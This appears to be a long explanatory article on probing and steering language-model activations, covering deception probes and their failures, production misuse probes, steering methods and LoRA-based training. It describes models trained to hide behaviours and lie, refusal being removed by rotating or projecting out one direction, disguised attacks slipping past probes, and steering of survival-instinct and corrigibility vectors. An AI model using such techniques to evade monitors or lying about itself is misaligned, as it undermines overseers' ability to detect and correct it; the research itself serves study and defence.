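The researchers describe the method as unsupervised, but it still needs some labels. PCA finds a direction v without them, but v and −v fit the data equally well, so the researcher needs a few labelled examples to learn which one corresponds to "true". The researchers also used labelled examples to choose the layer.

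### Logistic-regression probes

A probe is the older, fully supervised alternative. The usual kind is logistic regression, which models the probability that the concept is present as

P(concept | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

and adjusts the vector w and the number b until the labels in the training data are as probable as possible. The vector w is then a direction, like v. On the four statements it also points along (1,1).

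The methods give different directions in the earlier example of "cat" and "happy", where texts with neither concept are at (0,0), those with only "cat" at (1,0), those with only "happy" at (1,1), and those with both at (2,1). The mean difference for "cat" is the storage direction, (1,0). Logistic regression can use any direction that separates the labels, and with enough training it approaches the better detector, (1,−1). Steering by adding (1,−1) would add two units of "cat" and subtract one of "happy".

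When activations have many more dimensions than there are training examples, a linear probe can nearly always separate two groups of examples, even if the labels are random. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, a 2026 paper on refusal, trained linear probes on 24 politically sensitive prompts and 24 controls, using activations with thousands of dimensions (4,096 in one of the models). Perfect accuracy on those 48 prompts is therefore weak evidence that the probe would work on others. To check for this problem, the paper also trained "null probes" on unrelated contrasts such as food versus technology. If these do as well as the political probe, its accuracy is not evidence of anything specific to politics.

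### Four tests of a direction

Predicting a label is only one of four kinds of evidence that Zou and colleagues ask for:

- **Correlation:** Does the score predict the concept, including on inputs unlike those used to find the direction?
- **Manipulation:** Does strengthening or weakening the activation along the direction change behaviour as expected?
- **Termination:** Does performance drop when researchers remove the activation's component along the direction? If so, the model needed it.
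- **Recovery:** If researchers remove the concept entirely and then put back only this component, does performance return? If so, the component is sufficient.

In the four-statement example, removing the component along (1,1) moves both geography statements to (1,−1) and both arithmetic statements to (−1,1), so these two neurons no longer distinguish true from false. If a real model could still distinguish them after such a removal, the information must also be elsewhere in the model.

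Zou and colleagues used the first three tests to compare ways of finding a direction for utility, meaning how pleasant a situation is for the person in it. They used LLaMA-2-Chat-13B and pairs of scenarios, one better than the other. For the manipulation test, they cut 250 scenarios off midway and had the model continue each one while pushing it towards high or low utility. They then used a separate sentiment model to check which continuation was more positive.

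Logistic regression predicted utility most accurately, but strengthening or suppressing its direction changed behaviour little or not at all. A direction made by subtracting the "Hate" activation from the "Love" activation predicted and steered well, but removing it caused no noticeable drop in accuracy. PCA and a clustering method showed substantial effects in all three tests (prediction, steering and removal), and the mean difference did best overall.

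The logistic-regression direction did almost nothing, and Zou and colleagues concluded that it had picked out only a correlate of utility. A mismatch like the one in the cat example doesn't explain this result. The experiment tested one concept in one 2023 model and used a sentiment score as a proxy for utility, so it doesn't establish a ranking of methods, but it does show that high accuracy is a poor reason to expect control.

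### What the 2023 readings showed

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Zou and colleagues used a multiple-choice version with one right answer per question. Standard scoring treats the answer with the highest probability under the model as its choice, while reading uses the answer with the highest truthfulness score. Zou and colleagues also asked the model to rate each answer's truthfulness on a seven-step scale from "Very low" to "Very high".

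| LLaMA-2 chat model | Standard scoring | Asking for a rating | Reading a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0–58.9% |
| 13B | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6–54.2% |
| 70B | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9–69.8% |

The ranges cover three sources of examples, one of which had only five examples for finding the direction and five more for choosing the sign and layer. The sources were very different but gave similar results, which is decent evidence that the direction did not come from a quirk of one dataset.

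Zou and colleagues went further and concluded that the models were often dishonest, in that they knew the right answer and gave another. That seems too strong. Standard scoring measures which text is likely to come next, and misconceptions are common in text. Asking is the fairer comparison, and it closes much of the gap for the 70B model and nearly all of it for the 13B one. Only for the smallest model did reading recover a lot that asking did not. (Zou and colleagues also raised the standard scores by steering.)

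Zou and colleagues also built a lie detector by summing negated honesty scores over the middle 20 layers. The underlying direction distinguished instructed honesty from instructed dishonesty over 90% of the time on new statements. However, the detector also responded when a model was only discussing what would happen if it lied. A similar indicator for immorality rose when a model generated text about threatening children with a gun, but also on the words "use the gun" in a harmless passage. Zou and colleagues suggested that the phrase was strongly associated with immoral acts and that the indicator might not reliably track intent. Later work on deception probes has repeatedly encountered similar problems.

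### Deception probes in 2025 and 2026

Different metrics can give very different impressions of how well these detectors work. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It doesn't depend on the threshold above which an answer is flagged as a lie. A deployed detector needs such a threshold, and is then judged by the share of lies it catches and the share of honest answers it wrongly flags (its false positive rate).

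In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a linear probe that caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, replicated the work at the UK government's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. With that corrected, the probe caught 73.2%. If one response in 10,000 were a lie, such a detector would catch about 73 of the 100 lies in a million responses and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

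Cooney and colleagues then tested detectors on two kinds of lie. In the easier test, a system prompt told or pressured the model to lie about facts it knew. In the harder one, they trained models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. One such model believes that the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French but, when asked, says it has no information about the user's gender. The researchers kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth, because they had found limited evidence that earlier models of this kind believed the opposite of what they said. A model that has merely memorised a false answer isn't lying, so a probe that doesn't flag it hasn't made a mistake.

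The table gives median results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so 0.5 is chance.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained lies | AUROC, prompted → trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe following Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
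| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

The last of these uses output probabilities, not activations. The first probe had an AUROC of 0.75, so its scores tended to rank lies above honest answers. Its balanced accuracy was still close to chance, because the threshold had been set on ordinary conversations and was wrong for these models.

The two probes also seem to have failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues used a system prompt to produce the gender-hiding behaviour without training, the first probe was still near chance, so it apparently didn't generalise to this sort of lie. The "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 in that test, which suggests that training caused its lower accuracy on the trained models. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models, but this is partly due to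 how Cooney and colleagues selected the lies.

Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all the detectors worked better on more capable models, though only on prompted lies. Cooney and colleagues think that probes may be useful as one auditing tool among several, but are nowhere near supporting confident claims about what a model believes.

### What deception probes respond to

Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models, tests whether a probe works across different kinds of lie. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) explains that the lies differ in subject and in the model's reason for lying. In one set, the model tries to convince a user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. In another, it gives a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question because the right one could help someone build a weapon.

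In the hardest set, the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it has shown elsewhere that it knows. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's own probe for Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on this set, meaning it gave honest answers higher deception scores than lies in nearly nine out of ten comparisons. A probe trained the same way at the middle layer ranked the lies well but flagged none of them at the benchmark's threshold.

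Most of these lies, including 125 of Llama's 139, are some version of "I don't know". For Llama, a rule that only checks whether the reply denies knowledge gets an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations, so a high score on this set could come entirely from wording. To remove that clue, Al Zami and colleagues took the 190 replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. They tested directions made by subtracting the average activation when the model played honest characters from the average when it played deceptive ones, much as in LAT's honesty template. At Llama's middle layer, all of these directions scored within the range of random directions.

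Al Zami and colleagues had more success with a direction for knowledge. They asked the model 60 questions that it could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about private details that no one had recorded, and supplied the same denial as its answer each time. The mean-difference vector between the two sets separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. These results call for caution because a text classifier could tell the two sets of questions apart 95% of the time. But a second direction, built from more closely matched questions, met all 11 of the criteria that they had fixed in advance.

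This contrast is better designed than role-play because it varies what the model knows and keeps the reply fixed. It still doesn't produce a reliable detector. Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds to flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, and none of the six detectors they compared at those thresholds caught half of the lies on any model.

Probes on AI agents have the same difficulty with thresholds. *AgentDecept* (2026) replayed records of Gemini agents through a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on that model's activations. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the falsified records when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it allowed 1%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) adds that a monitor can reach an AUROC of even 0.998 through a shortcut in the test data, without identifying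 malicious content.

### Probes in deployed systems

Companies have had more success using probes to detect misuse. Misuse is easier to label than lying, because experts can usually recognize a request for help with a cyberattack by reading it, whereas labelling a lie requires knowing what the model believes. Probes also need very little extra computation, since the model has already computed the activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) estimates that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a separate 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion.

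Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind developed probes for cyberattack requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their simplest baseline averages a linear score over all n tokens of the prompt:

score = (1/n) Σⱼ w·hⱼ.

The average becomes useless when a short request sits inside a very long prompt. Suppose 100 tokens score +5 and the other 899,900 score −1. The average is about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the request. Taking the maximum of a smoothed score finds the request, but harmless text then has many more chances to trigger an alarm.

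The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected passes each activation through a small MLP, takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and uses the highest one. The weights depend on the activations, so tokens that seem relevant count for more. They trained the probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens:

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts |
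|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.69% | 99.13% | 47.56% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, maximum of smoothed score | 11.37% | 1.73% | 14.15% | 1.01% | 13.55% |
| Selected probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 42.46% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 8.58% | 6.06% | 20.65% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

A better way of combining tokens therefore solved most of the problem with long prompts. Kramár and colleagues found that training directly on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much. The better combining method did little against the disguised attacks, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten a request as part of a story. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

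Combining the probe with a language model gives better results. The system lets a request through if the probe's score is very low, flags it if the score is very high, and sends only the uncertain cases to the language model. A combination with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide. These findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

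Anthropic's system monitors whole exchanges for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its probe has to give a running score while the model writes, but the training labels apply to complete exchanges. Ordinary training would therefore teach the probe to raise its score during a harmless opening because some exchanges that begin that way later turn harmful. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by weighting the training loss towards the tokens the probe already scored as most harmful, and by averaging scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token couldn't trigger an alarm.

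When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system consults a separate classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Combining the probe and the classifier works better than using either alone, apparently because they make different mistakes. In about 1,700 hours of trying to break the system, testers found one serious vulnerability and no method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

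Cunningham and colleagues also ran the system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from December 2025, in a trial that did not affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%, so the classifier checked roughly 110 exchanges for each one the system would have refused. A probe with that many false alarms works well as a first filter because it takes little compute, but it would be unusable if it could refuse requests by itself.

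## Steering by adding, removing or rotating a direction

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, whereas a misuse probe only reads them. Every layer after the change works from the altered values. The weights stay the same, so the model returns to normal as soon as the researcher stops intervening. Zou and colleagues' manipulation and termination tests both rely on steering, but it is attractive mainly because it might control a model's behaviour without any training.

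### Four operations

The simplest operation is addition. If h is the activation, v the steering vector and α the steering strength, the new activation is

h′ = h + αv.

A positive α should strengthen the concept and a negative one should weaken it. In the four-statement example, adding (1,1) moves the false geography statement to the true one's position, but it also moves the true statement to (4,2), further along the truth direction than any of the original four. Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, regardless of how much of the concept the activation already contains. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) calls this a major limitation because the chosen strength doesn't fully determine the steered model's behavior.

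Zou and colleagues also describe a sign-dependent version,

h′ = h + sign(h·v) v,

which pushes each activation further towards whichever side it is already on. This amplifies a distinction, but only if zero falls between the two groups. All four statements have positive dot products with (1,1), so the formula would add (1,1) to every one of them. If we first measure each activation from the average of the four, (1.5,1.5), the true statements score 1 and the false ones −1, and the operation moves them apart.

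Projection removes the activation's component along v:

h′ = h − ((h·v)/(v·v)) v.

For the true geography statement, the fraction is 4/2, so we subtract (2,2) from (3,1) and get (1,−1). The false statement also ends up at (1,−1), as in the termination test. Adding (2,2) after the projection would move both to (3,1). Projecting and then adding gives every input the same amount of the concept, which addition alone does not do.

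Rotation turns the activation within a plane and keeps its length. Let b₁ and b₂ be perpendicular vectors of length 1 that define the plane, with b₁ pointing along the concept, and let p be the part of h that lies in the plane. Rotating to a target angle θ gives

h′ = h − p + |p| (cos θ b₁ + sin θ b₂).

At 0° the part in the plane points along the concept direction, at 90° it has no component along it, and at 180° it points the opposite way. In the example, b₁ is (1,1)/√2 and b₂ is (1,−1)/√2, so the true geography statement is at about 27° and the false one is at 45°. Rotating the false one to 27° gives roughly (1.9, 0.6), which has the same direction as (3,1) but is shorter.

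| Operation | True statement, from (3,1) | False statement, from (2,0) |
|---|---|---|
| Add (1,1) | (4,2) | (3,1) |
| Sign-dependent addition, measured from the average | (4,2) | (1,−1) |
| Project out (1,1) | (1,−1) | (1,−1) |
| Rotate to 27° | (3,1) | (1.9,0.6) |

### Vectors from contrasting prompts

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced activation addition (ActAdd), which needs only one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They pad the prompts to the same number of tokens, run the model on each, and subtract one prompt's activations from the other's at the input to a chosen layer. This gives one difference vector per token position. They multiply these vectors by a coefficient that sets the strength, add them to the activations of the user's prompt at the same layer, usually starting at the prompt's first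 token, and run the rest of the model as usual.

Adding the love-minus-hate vector made a model complete "I hate you because" with a declaration of love instead of an insult. Turner and colleagues tried different prompt pairs to find ones that worked, then chose the most compelling of three completions for each published example, so these examples show what steering can do but not how often it works. The systematic tests are better evidence. Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90%.

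Changing the tone of a text was harder. Turner and colleagues gave the model OPT the beginnings of film reviews and tried to steer it to continue them with the opposite sentiment. Steering raised the success rate from 44.5% to 56.4% for negative reviews and from 17.5% to 43.2% for positive ones. It also made the text less fluent. Perplexity, which measures how poorly another model predicts the text, more than doubled in both cases. Their claim of state-of-the-art results for turning negative reviews positive depends on a 66.9% success rate with the newer LLaMA-3. On OPT, a competing method, PREADD, reached 62.4%, though its perplexity was about three times as high as ActAdd's.

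A single prompt pair gives a noisy vector, because "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over hundreds of pairs. Each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question followed by two different answer letters, one matching the target behaviour and the other its opposite. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. If D is the set of questions, each with its matching and opposite letters, the steering vector at layer l is

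v = (1/|D|) Σ [h_l(question, matching letter) − h_l(question, opposite letter)],

with both activations read at the answer letter. The difference for one pair also contains the difference between "A" and "B". That part cancels out only if each letter is the matching one about equally often.

Panickssery and colleagues added the vector at every token after the user's prompt. They tested seven behaviours on Llama 2 chat models, using 50 new questions for each. The table shows the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter model gave to the matching answer for five of them:

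| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility (accepting correction or change) | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Most of the changes were in the intended direction, but adding the sycophancy vector slightly reduced sycophancy. Steering also added to the effect of prompting. A system prompt encouraging survival instinct raised the probability from 0.35 to 0.52, and adding the survival-instinct vector as well raised it to 0.78.

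The comparison with fine-tuning was mixed. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on the same multiple-choice questions and had GPT-4 score its answers to open-ended ones. Fine-tuning raised the survival-instinct score from 4.75 to 8.86, while steering raised it only to 5.66. Fine-tuning meant to increase sycophancy instead lowered the score from 0.58 to zero, while steering raised it to 1.26. The researchers had not tuned the training settings, so fine-tuning could probably have done better. The experiment does show that a vector built from single answer letters can affect whole paragraphs of free text.

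Steering had a small effect on general knowledge. On a two-choice version of MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, the average probability of the right answer was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it.

### Choosing the source activations

ActAdd builds its vectors from activations on short prompts, while contrastive activation addition uses activations from just after an answer. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested how much this choice matters by changing only the activations used to build the vector and keeping the steering operation the same. Their 20 targets included mentioning dogs, writing in an emoji-heavy style, refusing, and giving nonsensical answers. A response counted as a success only if another language model judged that it showed the target behaviour and was still readable.

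For the emoji target, the source could be an instruction to use emoji followed by a question, the same text with an emoji-filled answer, or the answer alone. Ye and colleagues read either the last token's activation or the average over all tokens. These are the average success rates across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters:

| Source text | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
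| Instruction and question | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Instruction, question and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

The best source for a steering vector was the last token before the model would start to answer. The answers themselves were the worst source, even though they visibly contain the target behaviour. Ye and colleagues conclude that a useful steering vector mostly represents what the model is about to do, and that activations representing what it has already written are less useful.

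One study tested steering vectors on 16 tasks in which the model has to turn one word into another, such as "big" into its opposite, "small". Once "small" appears in the text, the model no longer has to work out the opposite. Vectors taken just before the answer steered the model far better than vectors taken from text that included it. However, the vectors taken before the answer came from a single token, while the others were averaged over the whole text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of including the answer.

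Averaging over an answer can still work, as the 42.6% in the table shows. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is because a model writing in a given style is also preparing to continue in it, so activations from the middle of the answer contain some of the useful signal. To test this, they projected the direction found just before the answer out of vectors built from instruction, question and answer. Success fell from 52.1% to 30.5% on Gemma 2 9B and by smaller amounts on the other two models. This fits their explanation, but it isn't a strong test, because the removed direction was itself a good steering vector for the same target. Removing it would probably have lowered success somewhat under any explanation.

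Ye and colleagues' more practical result is a better way to build the contrast, which they call tail subtraction. Just before the model answers, its activation represents the question and the words leading up to the answer as well as the target. For the target "dog", one source text contains an instruction to write about dogs, three examples, and a last question whose answer breaks off after "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". To remove the extra content, they run the model on the full text and again on only the last question and unfinished answer, then subtract the second activation from the first. When they averaged these differences, tail subtraction raised success from 60.1% with ordinary negative examples to 86.3% on Gemma, from 34.8% to 54.6% on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 58.4% to 72.5% on Qwen2.5 7B.

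These percentages overstate what a user should expect, because each is the best result from a search over layers and strengths. When Ye and colleagues chose the settings on one set of questions and tested them on another, sources read just before the answer still beat the average over answers. The overall figures also give refusal and nonsense, with one target each, the same weight as the 11 topics together.

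Ye and colleagues' findings also cast doubt on Anthropic's persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 as directions for monitoring and controlling character traits. Ye and colleagues group these vectors with methods that average activations over text showing the target behaviour, but note that Chen and colleagues reached a different conclusion about source texts, based on a small set of traits. The disagreement is unresolved, so anyone building a vector for a new trait would do well to try both kinds of source.

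### Layer, position and strength

Researchers usually choose the layer by trying all of them. For contrastive activation addition, the best layer was 13 of 32 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and usually 14 or 15 of 40 in the larger model. Turner and colleagues also recommend middle layers, though their wedding vector worked best at layer 6 of 48 in GPT-2 XL.

Panickssery and colleagues found that a vector taken from layer 13 also worked at other layers, and worked even better at some earlier ones. The effect dropped steeply around layer 17, and they suggest that the model may already have used the relevant information by then. The drop may also be partly due to activations in the residual stream growing longer from layer to layer. The model rescales them before each attention and MLP step, so the effect of an added vector depends on how far it turns the activation. Adding a vector of length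 1 at right angles to an activation of length 10 turns it by about 6°, but an activation of length 100 turns by only about 0.6°. Panickssery and colleagues used the same strength at every layer and acknowledge that this could have skewed their choice of layer.

Methods also differ in which token positions they change. ActAdd changes a few positions at the start of the prompt, while Panickssery and colleagues change every position after the prompt. They suspect that steering fewer, better-chosen tokens would allow a larger change at each one before the text deteriorates.

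The formula for the last layer shows why strength needs care. Leaving aside the rescaling step, adding αv to the final activation multiplies the ratio between the probabilities of two tokens, whose vectors are γ(y₁) and γ(y₂), by

exp(αv·(γ(y₁) − γ(y₂))).

If a steering strength of 1 triples one token's probability relative to another's, a strength of 2 multiplies that ratio by nine and a strength of 3 by 27. In experiments at earlier layers, increasing the strength eventually degrades the text.

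In *DISCO*, Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025) turn this into a procedure for setting the strength. They search for the largest strength at which GPT-4o judges no more than 3% of responses to be ungrammatical or incoherent. Then they try ten strengths up to that limit and keep the one that produces the most target behaviour. A fair comparison of steering methods needs a procedure like this, because otherwise the method with the strongest setting can look best.

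They used the procedure to compare places inside a layer. Most researchers steer the residual stream or the outputs of attention heads, but Torop and colleagues steered the vectors that a head uses to compute its output. Each head computes a query at the current position, and a key and a value at every position up to it. The head's attention to position i depends on the dot product of the query q with the key kᵢ, and its output is the average of the values, weighted by attention. Adding αu to the query multiplies the ratio between the attention paid to positions i and j by

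exp(αu·(kᵢ − kⱼ)/√d),

where d is the length of these vectors. The head then draws more on tokens whose keys point along u. Adding a vector to every value simply adds it to the head's output, because the attention weights sum to 1. Adding the same vector to every key does nothing, because it changes all the scores equally.

Steering the input to the whole attention step changes queries and values with the same strength. Torop and colleagues found that queries could be steered three to eight times as strongly as values before the text deteriorated, so a shared strength leaves the queries understeered. Choosing the two strengths separately, and steering only the heads where the concept was easiest to read, usually worked better. On a scale from 1 to 4, Llama 3.1 8B's average score for corrigibility was 1.94 without steering, 2.78 with contrastive activation addition and 3.49 with this method.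 The method has variants that steer queries, values or both, and one of them ranked first in 13 of 16 comparisons.

### Refusal and rotation

Refusal is the most closely studied target of steering. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction largely governs whether a chat model refuses a request. Companies work hard to train models to refuse dangerous requests, so it is worrying that refusal can depend on such a small part of the model's activity. The concern is greatest for models with public weights, because anyone who runs one can change its activations. Researchers have since disputed whether one direction captures all of refusal.

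In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) tested rotation mainly on refusal. They argue that direction matters more than length because current models rescale activations before each attention and MLP step. If only direction matters, adding a steering vector also rotates the activation towards that vector, and a larger strength rotates it further. Projection, which removes the activation's component along the vector, rotates the activation until it is at right angles to the vector. Vu and Nguyen object that addition needs careful tuning at each layer and that projection does not allow partial suppression. The second objection is weak because a researcher can just as easily subtract half of the component.

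To choose a plane, Vu and Nguyen compute a mean-difference vector at two places in every layer. The vector most similar to the others becomes the first axis. For the second axis, they apply PCA to all the vectors, take the first component, and remove any part of it that lies along the first axis. They reason that the vectors from different layers all approximate one feature, so a plane that captures the variation between them should contain little else. They acknowledge that this is a heuristic and may not work equally well for other behaviours or models.

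They steered six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to angles every 10° around the circle. The models mostly refused in one arc and mostly complied in the opposite one. In between, some responses tactfully avoided the request and others began reluctantly but then answered it. The effect was weakest in Gemma 2 9B. Rotating in a random plane had little or no effect on refusal in five of the six models, which is good evidence that the chosen plane mattered.

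When Vu and Nguyen rotated every activation, the two smallest models, both with 3 billion parameters, often produced incoherent text. One of them, Qwen2.5 3B, responded to English prompts with fragments of refusals, mainly in Chinese. Vu and Nguyen attribute this to interference from other features in the plane of rotation.

That could happen because rotation replaces both of an activation's coordinates in the plane and keeps only their combined length. In the four-statement example, where the plane is the whole space, rotating either the false arithmetic statement or the false geography statement to 27° gives (1.9,0.6). The rotation changes truth as intended but also erases the topic. In a large model, the rotation leaves thousands of other dimensions unchanged, but it could erase other information represented in the plane.

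Vu and Nguyen's adaptive version rotates only those activations that already point towards the concept (h·b₁ > 0). This kept the perplexity of the steered text much closer to normal, but Qwen2.5 3B's benchmark scores still fell at rotation angles covering about a third of the circle. The other models mostly kept their scores, although each benchmark had only 100 questions, so small losses would have been hard to detect.

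### A new vector for each input

All the steering vectors so far are fixed, so they make the same change whatever the topic. This works if truth has the same direction for every topic, as it does in the four-statement example. If truth instead lay along (1,0) for geography and (0,1) for arithmetic, the mean difference over both topics would be (0.5,0.5), which would move every statement only partly in the right direction.

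Zou and colleagues therefore also computed a separate vector for each input, which they call a contrast vector. For honesty, they run the same question x once with the instruction "Give a truthful answer" and once with "Give an untruthful answer", and take the difference at layer l:

v_l(x) = h_l(x, truthful) − h_l(x, untruthful).

They then add a multiple of v_l(x) to the activation from the ordinary run.

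When steering several layers, the method computes the contrast vectors in order, because a change at layer 10 alters what layer 11 receives. A vector computed for layer 11 beforehand would be based on activations the model no longer has, and the researchers found that such a vector could lose some of its effect. The method therefore changes the earliest layer first, computes the next layer's vector with that change in place, and continues upwards. This takes over three times the usual inference compute, since the model processes each input under both instructions as well as in the ordinary way.

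In 2023, the extra computation made a large difference on TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions. These are the scores for LLaMA-2 chat models on the multiple-choice version:

| Method | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| ActAdd | 33.7% | 38.8% |
| Fixed reading vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| Contrast vector | 47.9% | 54.0% |

The ActAdd row is Zou and colleagues' own variant, which they say worked better than the original. They also report that prompting the models to be more truthful did not raise the standard score, so the improvement from contrast vectors doesn't come from the instruction alone. Steering the 7B model still gave a lower score than reading a truthfulness direction from its activations.

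Fixed vectors have since done better on newer models. Torop and colleagues report that contrastive activation addition raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on an updated TruthfulQA from 72.0% to 81.5%, and that steering queries and values raised it to 84.4%. Gemma 2 9B scored 83.5% without steering, 84.0% with contrastive activation addition and 87.7% with steered queries and values. The updated test offers only two answers per question, so guessing gets half right and the scores can't be compared with those from 2023. Torop and colleagues didn't test contrast vectors, so it's unclear whether a separate vector for each input would still have such a large advantage on these models.

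Using contrast vectors at inference triples the compute needed for every answer, which is a serious drawback for anyone running a model at scale. Zou and colleagues' alternative, LoRRA, uses contrast vectors only during training, so the finished model needs no extra runs.

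## Low-rank adapters that build the change into the model

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so the extra computation happens during training and the change applies to every later run without further intervention. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts billions of weights and produces a full new model to store for each behaviour. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains far fewer weights, and LoRRA uses LoRA to train a model towards chosen activations.

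### How LoRA changes a weight matrix

A weight matrix W turns an input vector z into the output Wz. LoRA freezes W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA.

If W takes in k numbers and puts out d, then A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. The rank r is small, often 8 or less. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B turns those into a change in the output, so the change is always a weighted sum of B's r columns. A square matrix of width 4,096 has 16,777,216 weights, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536, or about 0.4% as many.

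After training, the developer can compute W + BA once and store it in place of W. The merged model has the same size and speed as the original. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, note that merging is impractical when serving many adapters from one base model, and that swapping adapters while the model runs adds computation.

With a rank of 1, B is a single column u and A is a single row a, which gives

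(W + uaᵀ)z = Wz + (a·z)u.

A rank-1 adapter is a steering vector with an input-dependent weight, as Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) put it in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*. It adds u with weight a·z, whereas an ordinary steering vector adds u with the same weight α for every input. An adapter of rank r adds r such vectors, each with its own weight.

Suppose that the four statements from the first section are the inputs to a layer and that u is the truth direction, (1,1). With a = (½,½), the adapter adds 2u to the true statements and u to the false ones. With a = (½,−½), it adds u to both geography statements and subtracts u from both arithmetic ones. No choice of a adds the same nonzero multiple of u to all four statements, but an ordinary steering vector can. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a steering vector as a change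 to a layer's bias, the constant that a layer can add after multiplying by its weights. Standard LoRA does not change the bias. A rank-1 adapter can still add nearly the same vector to every input if the inputs all share a large component, because a can then point along that component.

The effect of u also depends on which matrix the adapter modifies. An MLP's second matrix writes to the residual stream, so u is a steering direction in the usual sense there. In a query matrix, u changes where a head attends, much as Torop and colleagues' method for steering queries does.

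### LoRRA, step by step

LoRA specifies the form of the change and leaves the training goal open. Most people use it to make certain texts more probable. Zou and colleagues used it in LoRRA to make the model's activations match a target, which they built from contrast vectors. One round of training works as follows:

1. Take an instruction and an ordinary response to it from a general dataset.
2. Put them into three templates. The neutral version x contains only the instruction and the response. For honesty, x⁺ adds "Give a truthful answer" to the instruction, and x⁻ adds "Give an untruthful answer". The response is the same in all three.
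3. Run the frozen original model on all three versions. At each target layer l, compute the contrast vector v_c = h_l(x⁺) − h_l(x⁻).
4. Set the target for that layer to t_l = h_l(x) + αv_c + βv_r, where v_r is an optional reading vector that stays the same for every input.
5. Run the model with its adapters on the neutral version, x, to get the activation h′_l(x).
6. Add up the distances ‖m(h′_l(x) − t_l)‖ over the target layers. The mask m is 0 at positions before the response and 1 from there on.
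7. Adjust A and B to reduce the total, then repeat with another example.

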